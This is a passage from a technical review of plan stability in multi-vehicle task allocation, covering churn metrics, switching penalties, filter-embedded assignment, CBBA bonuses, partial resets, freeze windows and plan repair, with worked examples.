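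Patrón and Birch then combine this with the difference between the final states that the plans should produce. If a state records only which tasks are done, both three-vehicle plans end in the same state. Weighting the two parts equally makes the plans 50 per cent similar. An operator who cares only that somebody deals with the boat may find that reasonable, but one who has just told the command centre that vehicle A will do it would not.

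### Nervous schedules

Manufacturers had the same trouble with production schedules. Material requirements planning (MRP) software works out what a factory must make or order, and when. *Less Nervous MRP Systems* reports that its users worried about "nervousness", the extreme sensitivity of a schedule to changes in estimates of the future, especially of demand. Inderfurth (2024), in *Analytical Planning Stability Research*, traces nervousness to planning over a rolling horizon, where each run uses new forecasts and adds one more period, and so changes orders from the previous run.

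Inderfurth separates whether an order exists from how large it is, which a single count would combine. He also distinguishes short-term stability, which concerns only the next period, from long-term stability over several periods. To compare systems of different sizes, researchers divide the observed change by the largest possible change. The three-vehicle replan changes all six entries that could change, so its stability is 0 on a scale from 0 to 1.

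One result he reviews bears on fixed replanning intervals. When a factory orders only at set times and there is always some demand, successive plans never differ in which periods have an order, though the quantities still change. A regular schedule therefore makes the timing of changes predictable but doesn't limit their size.

Schedulers also measure how far start times move. To apply this to the three vehicles, suppose that the tasks start at these times, counted in minutes from the replan:

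| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle, old plan | A | C | B |
| Vehicle, new plan | B | A | C |
| Start, old plan | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| Start, new plan | 2 | 5 | 10 |

*On the comparison of plans* (Geiger, 2010) reviews several ways of scoring such a change. Adding up all the shifts gives 3 minutes. Counting only the tasks that move earlier gives 2. The rationale is that an early start disrupts preparations, while other targets already penalise a late start. Counting reversals in task order gives 0, because the tasks still start in the order 1, 2, 3.

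Geiger's objection to all of these is that a change due in a minute counts the same as a change due next week. His own formula multiplies each shift by a weight that falls with the time left before the task:

*instability = Σⱼ I^(min(sⱼ, s′ⱼ) − t₀) · |s′ⱼ − sⱼ|*

Here *sⱼ* and *s′ⱼ* are the old and new start times, *t₀* is the present and *I* is a number below 1. Geiger proposes to get *I* by asking the person in charge. If that person says a change at the end of a ten-minute horizon matters 30 per cent as much as an immediate one, *I* is the tenth root of 0.3, or about 0.89. The weights for the three tasks are then 0.79, 0.55 and 0.34, and the instability is 0 × 0.79 + 2 × 0.55 + 1 × 0.34, or about 1.4.

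Task 1 adds nothing to this total because it still starts in two minutes, even though a different vehicle will do it. That may be right for a workshop, but an operator who has been watching vehicle A approach task 1 would probably find this the most startling of the three changes. A version better suited to vehicles would apply the same weights to tasks that are reassigned to a different vehicle. This gives 0.79 + 0.55 + 0.34, or about 1.7, compared with 3 for three immediate reassignments.

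### Why one measure cannot replace another

These differences would matter little if a plan that did well on one measure usually did well on the rest. In *The Metrics Matter! On the Incompatibility of Different Flavors of Replanning*, Talamadupula, Smith and Kambhampati (2014) used a simulated warehouse to test whether this is true. Forklifts and transports carried packages from shelves to packing stations until a package fell off or a carrier broke down and needed a tow truck. The team ran the same planner on 48 generated problems, each with 1 to 12 packages, so that differences between planners could not affect the comparison.

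The planner ran in three versions, each with a different aim. The first only had to find a workable new plan. The second had to keep as many of the old actions as possible. The third had to respect commitments, the points in the old plan where agents dealt with one another, such as a delivery to a packing station or a tow for a broken forklift. Each broken commitment carried the same penalty.

Planning without constraints was faster by orders of magnitude. The version that preserved actions stayed closest to the old plan, as expected, but it generally broke the most commitments, even more than planning from scratch. The researchers give two reasons. Even the most similar plan has to differ somewhere, and it may differ in the actions that others depended on. A preserved action may also no longer serve its purpose once the situation has changed.

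The evidence comes from one invented domain, and there is no data for problems the planner could not solve within 90 minutes. But one clear counterexample is enough to show that a new plan can be similar to the old one and still break promises. For example, a new vehicle plan might keep nine of ten assignments but drop the escort that a ship's captain is relying on.

### Rate and size

All of these measures describe one replan. Over a mission, the operator's experience also depends on how many there are. Consider two teams, each with twelve tasks shared among four vehicles:

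| In ten minutes | Team with frequent small replans | Team with rare large replans |
|---|---|---|
| Replans | 60 | 5 |
| Tasks that change vehicle at each replan | 1 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Assignments kept at each replan | 92% | 0% |
| Task moves in total | 60 | 60 |

The first team looks twelve times less stable than the second if we count replans, but far more stable if we measure the share of assignments kept. The total number of moves is the same for both. The first operator has to notice frequent small changes, while the second has to learn an entirely new plan every two minutes. None of these figures alone describes the difference between the two jobs, so a useful log records both the time between replans and the number of assignments that change at each one.

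A plan can change often and affect many vehicles each time. With the noise assumed in the three-vehicle example, 43 per cent of auctions produced a different plan from the one before. At one auction per second, the team would change its plan about 26 times a minute, and all three vehicles would switch each time.

### What the operator can see

The three-vehicle replan doesn't change the task list, so the plan distance is 0 at the strategic level and 6 at the tactical level. Designers therefore need to calculate any measure separately for each level.

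In OPS-USERS, the operator approves every change to the task list. However, the operator can only infer that vehicles have swapped tasks by seeing a vehicle icon turn on the map, if the map is on the screen at the time. A change in the order of a vehicle's tasks also appears only as a change of route.

Some plan changes never appear on the map because vehicles claim and release tasks during an auction, before any vehicle moves. A count of changes taken during the auction will therefore be higher than one taken after it. Tewari's analysis of damaged plans gives a way to estimate how many tasks are released. In a chain of *n* actions where each depends on the one before, the failure of a randomly chosen action affects *(n + 1)/2* actions on average. CBBA's release rule makes a bundle such a chain, so losing a random task from a bundle of four releases 2.5 tasks on average, though the vehicle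 may win some of them straight back.

Lott and Honary found this kind of hidden movement in their benchmark. With perfect delivery, the Performance Impact method reached a complete, conflict-free allocation in 97 of 100 trials but was stable in only 70. Nothing in the simulated world had changed, so any reassignment after reaching such an allocation was churn.

Whether the operator notices churn also depends on how often they check the plan. Suppose two drones swap targets every ten seconds and the operator checks every two minutes. The drones swap twelve times between checks, and because twelve is even, each ends up with the target it started with. The operator sees the same plan both times and may conclude that it is stable, even though the drones have used fuel and made no progress.

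### Do the numbers match what people notice?

Much of the case for stability is that it supposedly helps people. According to *A Theory of Intra-Agent Replanning*, Fox and colleagues argued that a stable plan reduces the cognitive load on human observers. Tewari calls their argument informal. *Order Matters* (2020), a study of how robots should explain their plans, links the effort of replanning to the number of changes, but presents the link as intuition.

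Talamadupula and colleagues (2014) are more specific about who is affected by a plan change. If other agents have built on the plan, they need to know which old actions have been removed, so the one-way count *|π \ π′|* fits. If a human supervisor wants an explanation, added actions need explaining too, so the two-way count fits. This reasoning is sensible, but their experiment included no human supervisors. Geiger would take the weights in his formula from a decision maker, and he left testing the formula to later research. Tewari adds a penalty for each unit of plan distance to account for the trouble a change causes overseers and other agents, and lets the designer choose the size of the penalty.

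Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016) came closest to a human test in *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*. They asked people to label each action in a robot's plans as explicable or not, and scored each plan by its share of explicable actions. They then fitted a statistical model that predicts the score from three distances, based on the plans' actions, causal links and sequences of states. The planner used the model to search for plans that people would find easier to understand, in a simulated car and on a delivery robot.

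However, they compared the robot's plan with the plan a person would expect, not an old plan with its replacement. The two comparisons can give very different results. When a hostile boat appears, for example, the operator expects at least one vehicle to leave its task. A plan that keeps every assignment would then have a perfect stability score but look wrong to the operator.

None of these works compares a formula's score with operators' own judgments of how much a plan had changed. Experimenters could easily test this by showing people pairs of plans with the same number of changed entries, varying how soon the changes fall due or whether the swapped vehicles are of the same type, and asking them to find the differences. Until somebody does this, we can only guess how a change that scores 6 affects the operator.

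## Penalising and filtering changes to the plan

The three vehicles all switched tasks for a gain of 1.2 per cent because the planner's score counted only tasks. A designer can correct this by subtracting a penalty from the score for each change from the old allocation. The planner still computes a new allocation at every update.

### A fixed switching penalty

The simplest version subtracts a switching penalty, a set amount *q* for every vehicle that gets a different task:

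*penalised score = score of the new plan − q · (number of vehicles reassigned)*

In the example, the old plan (A1, B3, C2) is worth 25.0 and the new one (A2, B1, C3) is worth 25.3. The new plan reassigns three vehicles, so a central planner adopts it only if 25.3 − 3*q* is more than 25.0, which means the penalty *q* must be below 0.1.

That is the right result if B's score rose from 9.9 to 10.1 through an error in the data. But if B really has drifted closer to task 1, the planner passes up a real gain. With the penalty set at 0.15, it keeps the old plan because the gain of 0.3 is smaller than the total penalty of 0.45. It reaches the same result when it recalculates a second later, so the team forgoes the 0.3 for as long as the scores stay the same. A large gain still changes the plan immediately. If B's score jumps to 11.0, the new plan is worth 26.2 and beats the old one even after the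 penalty.

The most the team can lose this way is the penalty times the number of vehicles, here 0.45, provided the planner finds the plan with the best penalised score. The delay depends on how fast the situation changes. Without a penalty, the central planner leaves the old plan once B's score passes 9.8. With a penalty of 0.15 per vehicle, it switches only when the score passes 10.25. If B's score rises slowly, by 0.1 points a minute, the penalty delays the switch by four and a half minutes.

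The right size for *q* depends on the noise. A penalty that suppresses errors of 0.2 does little against errors of 2, and a penalty chosen for a poor camera is larger than necessary when the target broadcasts its own position.

Planners had used such penalties before 2004. Mehdi Alighanbari credits Kastner and colleagues, who worked on auctions, and Tierno and Khalak, who worked on time-critical planning, with adding a term to the objective that penalises changes to the plan. He criticised both methods for comparing the new plan only with the previous one and for not accounting for noise.

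### Limiting how fast the plan can turn over

Alighanbari, Bertuccelli and How presented their alternative, filter-embedded task assignment, at an AIAA conference in 2004. Alighanbari (2004), in *Task Assignment Algorithms for Teams of UAVs in Dynamic Environments*, his master's thesis, derives it from a simplified problem. A team of *m* vehicles must choose *m* of *N* targets, and it doesn't matter which vehicle goes where. A plan is then a list of *N* ones and zeros, and the overlap of two plans is the number of targets they share. Alighanbari first required each plan *xₖ* to overlap with the one before it by at least

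*xₖ₋₁ · xₖ ≥ m − F*

where *F* is the number of changes allowed per run. After two runs the overlap with the original plan is at least *m* − 2*F*, after three runs *m* − 3*F*, and so on. The plan therefore needs at least *m*/*F* runs to change completely.

An overlap that falls in a straight line like this has a counterpart in signal processing, the Bartlett window, and its bandwidth gives a formula for the planner's:

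*bandwidth ≈ 1.5 · F / (m · T)*

Here *T* is the computation interval. The limit turns the planner into a low-pass filter, which lets slow fluctuations through and weakens fast ones. With twenty vehicles, replanning every second and at most one target change each time, the bandwidth is 0.075 cycles per second, so the plan can follow developments that take about 13 seconds or longer. With four vehicles under the same limit, the bandwidth is 0.375 cycles per second. A planner that runs once a second can't produce fluctuations faster than 0.5 cycles per second, so the limit filters out very little in a small team.

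The formula describes how quickly the whole plan can change completely. One drone can still switch between two targets every run, because that is only one change per run.

A cap can also block an improvement when tasks belong to particular vehicles. In the example, going from the current plan, worth 25.0, to the better one, worth 25.3, requires all three vehicles to change task at once. If at most two may change in one run, every other plan within reach is worth 22.1 or less, so the planner keeps the current plan however many times it runs.

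A hard cap on changes also sometimes leaves no feasible plan, for instance when two chosen targets disappear at once and the planner may replace only one. Alighanbari avoided this by having the objective penalise changes to the plan, which brings back the problems of a fixed penalty.

He also tried limiting each target separately, so that a target could enter or leave the plan only after its entry had stayed the same for three runs, or for five. Plans changed less often, but noise still affected them, because when the wait ended the entry followed whatever error was present at that moment. A real change could be delayed by up to two runs with the three-run limit and four with the five-run limit.

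### Penalties that follow the flicker

Alighanbari computed two plans at every run to separate a flickering assignment from one that has changed for good. The unfiltered plan is the best one given the latest data, but the vehicles carry out the filtered plan.

His first rule used the last three unfiltered plans. If a target's entry had changed in both of the last two steps, the filtered plan kept its own previous entry for that target. Otherwise it copied the unfiltered plan.

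This stops noise that flips an entry at every run, but not noise that flips it every second run. An entry that reads 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 never changes twice in a row, so every change gets through. Alighanbari intended this, assuming that changes at that pace were real, but noise can be that slow too. The rule also prolongs an isolated error. If the unfiltered entry reads 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, the filtered one reads 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, and the false target stays in the plan for two runs instead of one.

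The fuller version looks further back and replaces the rule with a penalty. The planner chooses the filtered plan *y* that will

maximise *Σᵢ cᵢ · yᵢ − Σᵢ βᵢ · |yᵢ − yᵢ′|*

where *cᵢ* is the current estimate of target *i*'s value, *yᵢ′* is its entry in the previous filtered plan and *βᵢ* is the price of changing that entry. The price is a weighted count of recent changes in the unfiltered plan:

*βᵢ = b₁ · δᵢ₁ + b₂ · δᵢ₂ + b₃ · δᵢ₃ + …*

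Each *δᵢⱼ* is 1 if the unfiltered entry changed *j* runs ago and 0 if it didn't, and the weights *b* shrink with age. With invented weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, the prices look like this:

| When the unfiltered entry changed | Price of changing the filtered entry now |
|---|---|
| In each of the last three runs | 0.7 |
| One and three runs ago | 0.5 |
| Two runs ago | 0.2 |
| Three runs ago | 0.1 |
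| Not in the last three runs | 0 |

Following the slow flicker that the first rule missed now incurs a penalty of 0.2 or 0.5. This is smaller than the penalty for fast flicker, so the filter still suppresses slow noise less, and it doesn't suppress noise slower than its memory at all. Delay also depends on recent noise. A change after a quiet period carries no penalty and takes effect at once, but a real change during a noisy period is delayed until the penalty falls, unless the change is large enough to outweigh it.

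Alighanbari tested the method on a planner that had to choose two of four targets at each of 30 steps. Every target had a nominal value of 5, with random errors of up to 0.5 either way. The unfiltered plan changed in response to these errors much more than the filtered one did. He then raised the value of target 2 by 0.7 at step 7 and cut it by 1.4 at step 16, and the filtered plan responded to both changes.

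It could do so, even though the real changes were hardly larger than the noise, because the penalty for changing a target's entry depends on how often that entry changes in the unfiltered plan. While all four targets are worth 5, chance alone moves each of them in or out of the unfiltered plan at half of the steps, so the penalties stay high. Once target 2 is worth 5.7, it is among the best two about 98 per cent of the time, so its unfiltered entry rarely changes and the penalty drops to almost nothing. The penalty is also very low after the target's value falls to 4.3, because target 2 is then outside the best two about 98 per cent of the time.

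As long as the targets are really worth the same, filtering loses no score. On the planner's noisy data, the unfiltered plan appears to be worth 10.4 on average and a plan that never changes 10.0, but the extra 4 per cent comes entirely from picking whichever targets the errors overvalue at that step. After a real change, the filtered plan loses some score until it catches up. Alighanbari plotted the two plans one above the other but didn't measure the lag or the loss.

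In a larger test, 20 vehicles chose among 40 targets for 100 steps, and consecutive plans overlapped much more with filtering than without it. The method is designed to produce high overlap, so this confirms that the filter works as intended, but it doesn't show whether the vehicles reached more targets.

### A bonus for the current holder in CBBA

A penalty on the whole plan is awkward in an auction, because a vehicle doesn't know how many others its bid will displace. Bertuccelli and colleagues therefore turned the penalty into a bonus. When a vehicle bids on a task that was already in its bundle, it adds an amount *Δ* to its score:

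*c̃ᵢⱼ = cᵢⱼ + Δ* if vehicle *i* already had task *j*, and *c̃ᵢⱼ = cᵢⱼ* if it didn't

They describe the two forms as equivalent, which is true while the number of assigned tasks stays the same. When a new task appears, a penalty on every changed entry counts against assigning it to a vehicle, whereas a bonus for old tasks doesn't.

The bonus for a task does not depend on the vehicle's other tasks, so diminishing marginal gain still applies and CBBA still converges. CBBA also still guarantees at least 50 per cent of the best score, but scores now include the bonuses.

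The three-vehicle auction gives an idea of how much the bonus helps. Assume the same noise in B's score as before, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and one auction per second. To see the price of this stability, assume in the last two columns that there is no noise and that B's score really climbs by 0.1 a minute from 9.9:

| Bonus | Plan changes per minute caused by noise | Minutes until a real climb leads to a switch | Gain the team is missing by then |
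|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 7 | 3 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | 5 | 0.6 |

A bonus of twice the standard deviation removes about 97 per cent of the changes. It delays the switch by four minutes, during which the team misses at most 0.6 points out of 25. This looks like a good trade-off when errors are independent from one second to the next, as they are here. A lasting error, such as a drone's misjudged position, would more often cause a change despite the bonus.

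The bonus protects each task separately, and the auction doesn't add up the changes that follow when a vehicle loses one. If B's score for task 1 is 10.3 and the bonus is 0.2, B outbids A by 0.1 and all three vehicles switch. A central planner with a penalty of 0.2 per vehicle would compare a gain of 0.5 with a total penalty of 0.6 and keep the current assignments.

Bertuccelli and colleagues tested the bonus on two drones and three targets, with random errors in the targets' scores. Without it, one drone kept switching among all three targets and settled on target 2. With it, the drone went to target 1, which was the best choice. In another example, the plain auction gave the first drone all three targets, then only target 3 for two steps, then targets 1 and 2, and towards the end only target 2. With the bonus, the plan settled by the fourth step on the optimal division, which gave targets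 2 and 3 to the first drone and target 1 to the second.

So damping led to a better final plan in these examples without lowering the score. But the examples are single runs, and Bertuccelli and colleagues called their results preliminary, so they don't establish a typical delay or loss in score.

Their full system, which also routed drones around obstacles, planned visits to 50 fixed targets in less than three seconds, with one to eight drones. They also had three simulated drones chase cars whose movements came from a field exercise, replanning the routes every ten seconds. The part of each route just ahead of the drone changed little. The team reported no run without the bonus for comparison, and the time-discounted score already favours nearby cars, which alone may have steadied that part of the route.

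They let the designer choose the size of the bonus, but were working on a way to set it from recent plan changes, as the filter does.

### Hedging against uncertain scores

Besides damping noise once it has reached the scores, a planner can allow for it beforehand by favouring tasks whose value is more certain. Alighanbari, Bertuccelli and How (2006), in *A Robust Approach to the UAV Task Assignment Problem*, combined this robust planning with their filter and called the result robust filter-embedded task assignment (RFETA). Robust plans are less sensitive to errors but can be too cautious over a long mission, while frequent replanning uses the latest data but can cause churn. In their simulations, the combination improved the plans' worst-case behaviour and limited churn. Alighanbari reported in his 2007 doctoral thesis that it performed better than either part alone.

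One simple way to hedge is to subtract a margin from every uncertain score. In the three-vehicle auction, only B's score for task 1 is uncertain. If the planner subtracts one standard deviation, 0.2, from that score, noise changes the plan between seven and eight times a minute instead of 26. A bonus of 0.2 has about the same effect. With both the hedge and the bonus, noise changes the plan only 0.7 times a minute.

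A bonus of 0.4 on its own does equally well, but the plan settles differently. With this larger bonus, A holds task 1 about 91 per cent of the time, because B keeps the task for a while whenever it gets it through a lucky estimate. A's share rises to about 99 per cent with the hedge and the smaller bonus, because B's claim then rests on an uncertain score. An operator who wants the most predictable vehicle on an important task would probably favour the hedge.

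As with the larger bonus, a real climb in B's score leads to a switch after five minutes instead of one, because B's true score has to reach 10.4 before B would be expected to take the task from A. Better sensing would remove this extra delay, since the margin shrinks with the uncertainty, whereas a fixed bonus stays the same however good the data become.

### Switching costs in 2025 and 2026

Recent designs still use the fixed penalty. Cline and colleagues add *λ* times the number of changed entries to the objective their planner minimises. The three-vehicle switch changes six entries, so a *λ* above 0.05 would prevent it. Because the penalty is proportional to each change, not to its square, the planner tends to make a few clear changes instead of many slight shifts of effort. This should also make the changes easier for a person to follow.

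Their tests had four robots and three tasks, and each robot could do only certain tasks. In one test, robot 2's progress readings became noisy and the planner took it off task 2. Robot 1 left task 0 to replace it, and the idle robot 3 took over task 0. Given what each robot could do, this was the only way to keep all three tasks covered, so a planner without a switching penalty would have had to make the same changes. The same is true of the second reported handover. Cline and colleagues list a comparison with the penalty switched off but give no figures for it, so the benefit of the penalty remains unmeasured.

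The handovers came 11 and 8 steps after the faults began, or about one second. The fault detector caused this delay. It declares a fault only after several alarms in a row, which filters the data before they reach the planner. If a single reading gives a false alarm 5 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, three readings in a row will all give false alarms about 0.01 per cent of the time. Requiring three alarms also means that a real fault reaches the planner at least two readings later.

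Other designs vary the penalty with circumstances. In *CC-OPI*, a method for drone swarms with limited communication, the penalty for taking a task from another drone depends on how much spare time remains before the task's deadline. The penalty is zero while there is plenty of time, so the drones trade the task freely, and it rises steeply once the spare time falls below a set level. This discourages changes when they would do the most damage, but it also makes a wrong assignment hardest to correct when the least time remains.

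*LAEI* requires a swap between two drones to beat a set margin, which acts as a fixed penalty. Considering only pairs takes little computation and limits each accepted change to two vehicles. Like the two-vehicle cap, though, it misses exchanges that improve the plan only when three drones take part.

Satellite networks have a closely related problem. Low-orbit satellites pass overhead quickly, so users on the ground must keep switching between them, and each handover can interrupt service. *Joint Satellite Power Consumption and Handover Optimization for LEO Constellations* (2025) applies a penalty of 0.5 for changing beams, to trade some immediate throughput for steadier connections. Its baseline policy always uses the nearest satellite and optimises neither handovers nor power, so the comparison can't isolate the penalty's effect.

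*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Joint Handover Management and Power Allocation* (2026) uses three penalties for handovers between satellites. The penalty is smallest within one orbital layer, larger between neighbouring layers, and largest between the lowest and highest layers, because larger gaps in altitude cause longer interruptions. A vehicle planner could similarly penalise replacing a drone with a boat more than exchanging two identical drones.

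Switching costs can make the best plan hard to compute. *Handover Cost Optimization in LEO Satellite Networks* (2026) proves that minimising total handover cost is NP-hard even with only two time slots, so no known method solves every large case quickly. The difficulty comes from combining switching costs with limits on each satellite's capacity. If every vehicle holds one task, a switching penalty only changes the score of each vehicle-task pairing, and fast exact assignment methods still work.

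From the start, researchers argued for damping partly out of concern for the operator. Alighanbari argued in 2004 that a person would find continuous reassignment undesirable, and Bertuccelli and colleagues added in 2009 that it could lead to more human errors. Neither tested these claims on people, and their penalties applied to changes in the vehicles' plan rather than to the operator's effort in following them.

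In *Communication-Aware Heterogeneous Graph Learning for Decentralized Multi-Human Multi-Robot Task Allocation*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe software that learns by trial and error to manage simulated teams, with up to 16 robots, 6 operators and 112 tasks. Its reward falls when an operator switches from one robot to another, with some exceptions, but there is no such penalty when a robot changes task. This is closer to what a supervisor would care about. But the operators are simulated too, with assumed skills and rates of fatigue, so the size of the penalty is still the designers' guess.

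## Limiting when a plan is reopened and how much of it

Even with a switching penalty, the planner reopens the whole plan at every update. Designers can also restrict when the planner may reopen the plan, or how much of it may change each time. Such restrictions are probably easier for an operator to use than a penalty of 0.15 points, because the operator knows what to rely on under a rule like "Nothing due in the next three minutes will change."

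### Acceptance thresholds

An acceptance threshold is the minimum improvement a new plan must offer before it replaces the old one or reaches the operator. One example is the 10 per cent margin that Cummings and colleagues give for the OPS-USERS replan button, which applies only to the task list. If the same margin applied to the vehicles' own assignments, the current plan in the three-vehicle example (A1, B3, C2), worth 25.0, could be replaced only by a plan worth at least 27.5. The rival plan (A2, B1, C3) is worth 25.3, so all three vehicles would keep their tasks.

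The threshold also delays real gains. If B is drifting towards task 1 and its score climbs by 0.1 a minute from 9.9, the new plan doesn't pass the threshold until that score reaches 12.3, 24 minutes later. By then the team is scoring 2.5 points less than it could. A switching penalty of 0.15 per vehicle would delay the switch by only three and a half minutes. The threshold is also far stricter than the noise requires, since 12.3 is twelve standard deviations above B's starting score.

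A threshold on the gain needed to change the plan can turn frequent small changes into a rare large one, which may be harder for an operator to absorb. Suppose that every minute a different pair of vehicles could swap tasks and improve the plan by 2 per cent. If these opportunities stay open, the fifth brings the total gain to 10 per cent, which is enough to meet the threshold, and ten vehicles change tasks at once. If each opportunity closes before the next one opens, the available gain never exceeds 2 per cent and the team takes none of them, although it could have been 2 per cent better off the whole time.

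A percentage threshold also becomes harder to meet as the team grows. A newly found boat worth 8 points adds 32 per cent to a plan worth 25, but only 8 per cent to a larger team's plan worth 100, so the button would stay dark. An exception for new hostile targets would solve this. The experiment by Cummings and colleagues can't show whether 10 per cent is a good threshold, because they replaced it with prompts at fixed intervals.

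### Releasing only part of the plan

A threshold applies to finished plans. A partial reset instead limits which assignments the planner may reconsider. Buckman developed CBBA with partial replanning (CBBA-PR), which he later published with Choi and How, as a compromise between keeping all the bundles and clearing them all when a new task appears. Its team-wide version works like this:

1. The vehicles finish an auction and agree on the winning bids for all existing tasks.
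2. When a new task appears, each vehicle sorts the winning bids and picks out the lowest in the team, up to an agreed number.
3. Vehicles that hold these tasks remove them from their bundles and paths, and every vehicle clears the old bids and winners for them.
4. The vehicles bid on the released tasks and the new one, keeping the rest of their bundles.
5. They exchange bids and settle conflicts as usual until they agree.

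The vehicles have to release the tasks with the lowest bids. CBBA settles tasks in descending order of bid, so releasing the lowest is like returning the auction to a late round and resuming it with one more task on offer. If the vehicles released tasks at random, their bids would no longer fall steadily from one round to the next, and the team might never agree.

If the team releases *r* tasks and the network's diameter is *D*, agreement takes at most

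*(r + 1) · D*

rounds of messages. With 80 existing tasks and a diameter of three, a full reset takes up to 243 rounds, while releasing 24 tasks takes up to 75. At ten rounds a second, that is about 24 seconds against 7.5. If new tasks arrive every 15 seconds, a team that always clears everything might still be negotiating when the next one appears. Buckman counts this as a form of churn, because the vehicles can spend the mission replanning without ever carrying out a plan.

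A designer can also use the time available to set the number of tasks released. If the team must agree within six seconds, it can release about 20 tasks with the same diameter and message rate.

Buckman tested the method in 100 random layouts, each with eight simulated vehicles and 80 tasks, adding eight new tasks one after another. A partial reset that released 24 tasks took fewer rounds than a full reset but more than no reset. In one run he plotted in detail, the full reset left the team without an agreed plan for about three seconds while further tasks arrived. With the partial reset, the team reached agreement before each new task arrived.

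Plans from the partial reset generally scored higher than those with no reset and close to those from a full reset. But the scores varied widely, and in some layouts the team did as well or better with no reset, because even a full reset assigns tasks greedily and can produce a worse plan. The saving in time is proven, but the small loss of quality was observed in these particular layouts, where the vehicles had room for more tasks. Buckman expected resets to help more consistently when vehicles are nearly full.

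He also tried a simpler version in which every vehicle releases its own three lowest bids. This was faster than a full reset on average, but some runs took just as long. One vehicle's lowest bid may be among the highest in the team, and releasing it reopens nearly the whole auction.

For an operator, the main benefit is a limit on how many existing tasks can change vehicle, here 24 of 80. But CBBA-PR picks those tasks by bid, not by how soon they are due. If a drone is due to search an area on its way to a distant hostile boat, the search may have the lower bid, and a partial reset could take the search away from the drone seconds before it arrives.

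A vehicle whose bundle is already full can also offer to drop its lowest-bid task in exchange for the new one, lowering its bid by the value of the task it would lose. If it wins, the other vehicles bid for the dropped task. A second full vehicle may then drop a task to take that one, and the exchanges can continue until they amount to a full replan, unless the designer allows them only for the new task. In Buckman's simulations, allowing these exchanges brought the results much closer to those of a full reset.

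The team can also estimate whether a reset is worth the trouble before starting one. Each vehicle works out the score it would add by fitting the new task into its present path. It then works out what the task would be worth if it dropped everything else and went straight there. The team compares the best of each:

*H = (best gain without a reset) / (best score for the new task alone)*

In the earlier example of a drone with a busy path, the new task was worth 9.0 if the drone went straight there but only 3.6 if it left the task until last. If no other vehicle can do better, *H* is 0.4, so a team that requires at least 0.8 would reset. If another drone could fit the task in for a gain of 8.0, *H* would be 0.89 and that drone would take the task without a reset. The estimate optimistically assumes that teammates pick up all the dropped tasks at no loss, so the rule tends to trigger more resets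 than necessary.

### Freeze windows and minimum commitments

A freeze window prevents changes to assignments that are due within a set time. In the three-vehicle example, suppose task 1 starts in two minutes, task 2 in seven and task 3 in nine. A three-minute window keeps A on task 1. B and C could still trade, but that would cut their combined score from 15.0 to 11.2, so the plan stays the same and the team gives up the gain of 0.3, as it would under a threshold. With a one-minute window, all three vehicles would switch.

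A freeze window does not reduce churn in the part of the plan beyond it. The earlier drone that wavers between two targets, each 5 kilometres or five minutes away, needs 50 minutes on average to reach one when it chooses again every 30 seconds. With a three-minute freeze window, it commits once it is within 3 kilometres of a target. Getting that close takes 16 half-kilometre legs on average, or 8 minutes, and the remaining 3 minutes bring the average flight to 11 minutes. But if the planner runs every three seconds, the drone wanders for 80 minutes on average before it reaches the window.

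A minimum commitment time avoids this by counting from the moment a vehicle takes a task. If the drone must keep each choice for two and a half minutes, it needs an average of four 2.5-kilometre legs and arrives after ten minutes, however often the planner runs. A five-minute commitment takes it directly to its first choice. However, the drone may keep flying for most of that time towards a boat the operator has just labelled friendly. Both rules therefore need exceptions, such as cancelled tasks, low fuel and direct orders, and each exception makes the operator less sure that the plan will hold.

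Research on factory scheduling provides some evidence on how long a frozen stretch should be. *Enhancing Rolling Horizon Production Planning Through Stochastic Optimization* (2024) used simulations to compare schedules that fixed production quantities for different numbers of periods. Flexibility helped when the plant had spare capacity, but the closer the plant ran to its limit, the longer the fixed stretch had to be to prevent nervousness. Vehicles with long bundles may also need longer frozen stretches, because CBBA's release rule frees more tasks when a busy vehicle loses one.

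But a factory's orders stay where they are during a long freeze, whereas a hostile boat can leave the area. A vehicle team is also often busiest when new targets are appearing. A late change to a production schedule wastes materials and preparation, but a drone can turn round in seconds, so more of the burden may fall on the person following the plan.

Air traffic control is closer in pace to supervising a vehicle team. Software that sequences arriving aircraft generally freezes their order once they are within a set flying time of the airport, so controllers and crews can prepare for one landing order. But the aircraft share a runway, so moving one can shift all those behind it, and controllers know about most arrivals well in advance. Drones heading for separate targets don't queue, and a new target may appear without warning after their plan is frozen. The freeze time that suits an airport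 is therefore a poor guide to what suits a vehicle team.

### Repairing the plan or starting again

When an event breaks a plan, the planner can repair the damaged part instead of starting again. If vehicle B breaks down in the three-vehicle example, a repair keeps A on task 1 and C on task 2 and drops task 3, for a total value of 17.0. A fresh plan keeps A on task 1 but moves C to task 3 and drops task 2, for a total of 17.2. The fresh plan is worth 1.2 per cent more, but it removes two assignments and adds one, while the repair only removes one.

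Fox and colleagues found that repair preserved much more of a plan than planning afresh, but a repaired plan may still disrupt others who rely on it. In *Plan Commitment*, Babli, Sapena and Onaindia (2023) tested this with two agents that shared an environment and had separate goals. In one simulated world, a Mars rover announces where it will leave a camera, and another rover plans to pick it up there. The experimenters made the first agent's plan fail and checked whether its new plan made the second agent's plan fail too.

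They compared planning afresh with two kinds of repair. One kept the new plan's actions as similar as possible to the old ones. The other tried to keep the resources that the old plan had booked, such as vans, cameras and doors to be unlocked, even if the actions changed. Each method faced 20 random failures in each world:

| Trials in which the second agent's plan failed | Planning afresh | Keeping similar actions | Keeping booked resources |
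|---|---|---|---|
| Deliveries | 17 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| Mars rovers | 12 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Robots and locked doors | 13 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Keeping similar actions barely helped the second agent, and in the delivery world it increased that agent's average delay from 416 to 746 time units. Keeping the booked resources cut the delay to 95. Similarly, in the warehouse experiment by Talamadupula and colleagues, preserving actions broke more commitments than planning from scratch.

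In the delivery world, the agent doing the repair lost an average of 134 time units when it kept its bookings, compared with 35 when it made a new plan. In four of the 20 trials, the two agents together lost more time with the repair than they would have with a new plan. Babli and colleagues point out that a repair can waste time when the second agent doesn't depend on the first.

The worlds were designed so that the agents could disrupt each other, and each method used a different planning program, which may account for some of the difference in results. Still, the result suggests that a vehicle planner should record which assignments other people or vehicles are relying on. When it repairs a plan, it should protect a promised escort before an ordinary search task.

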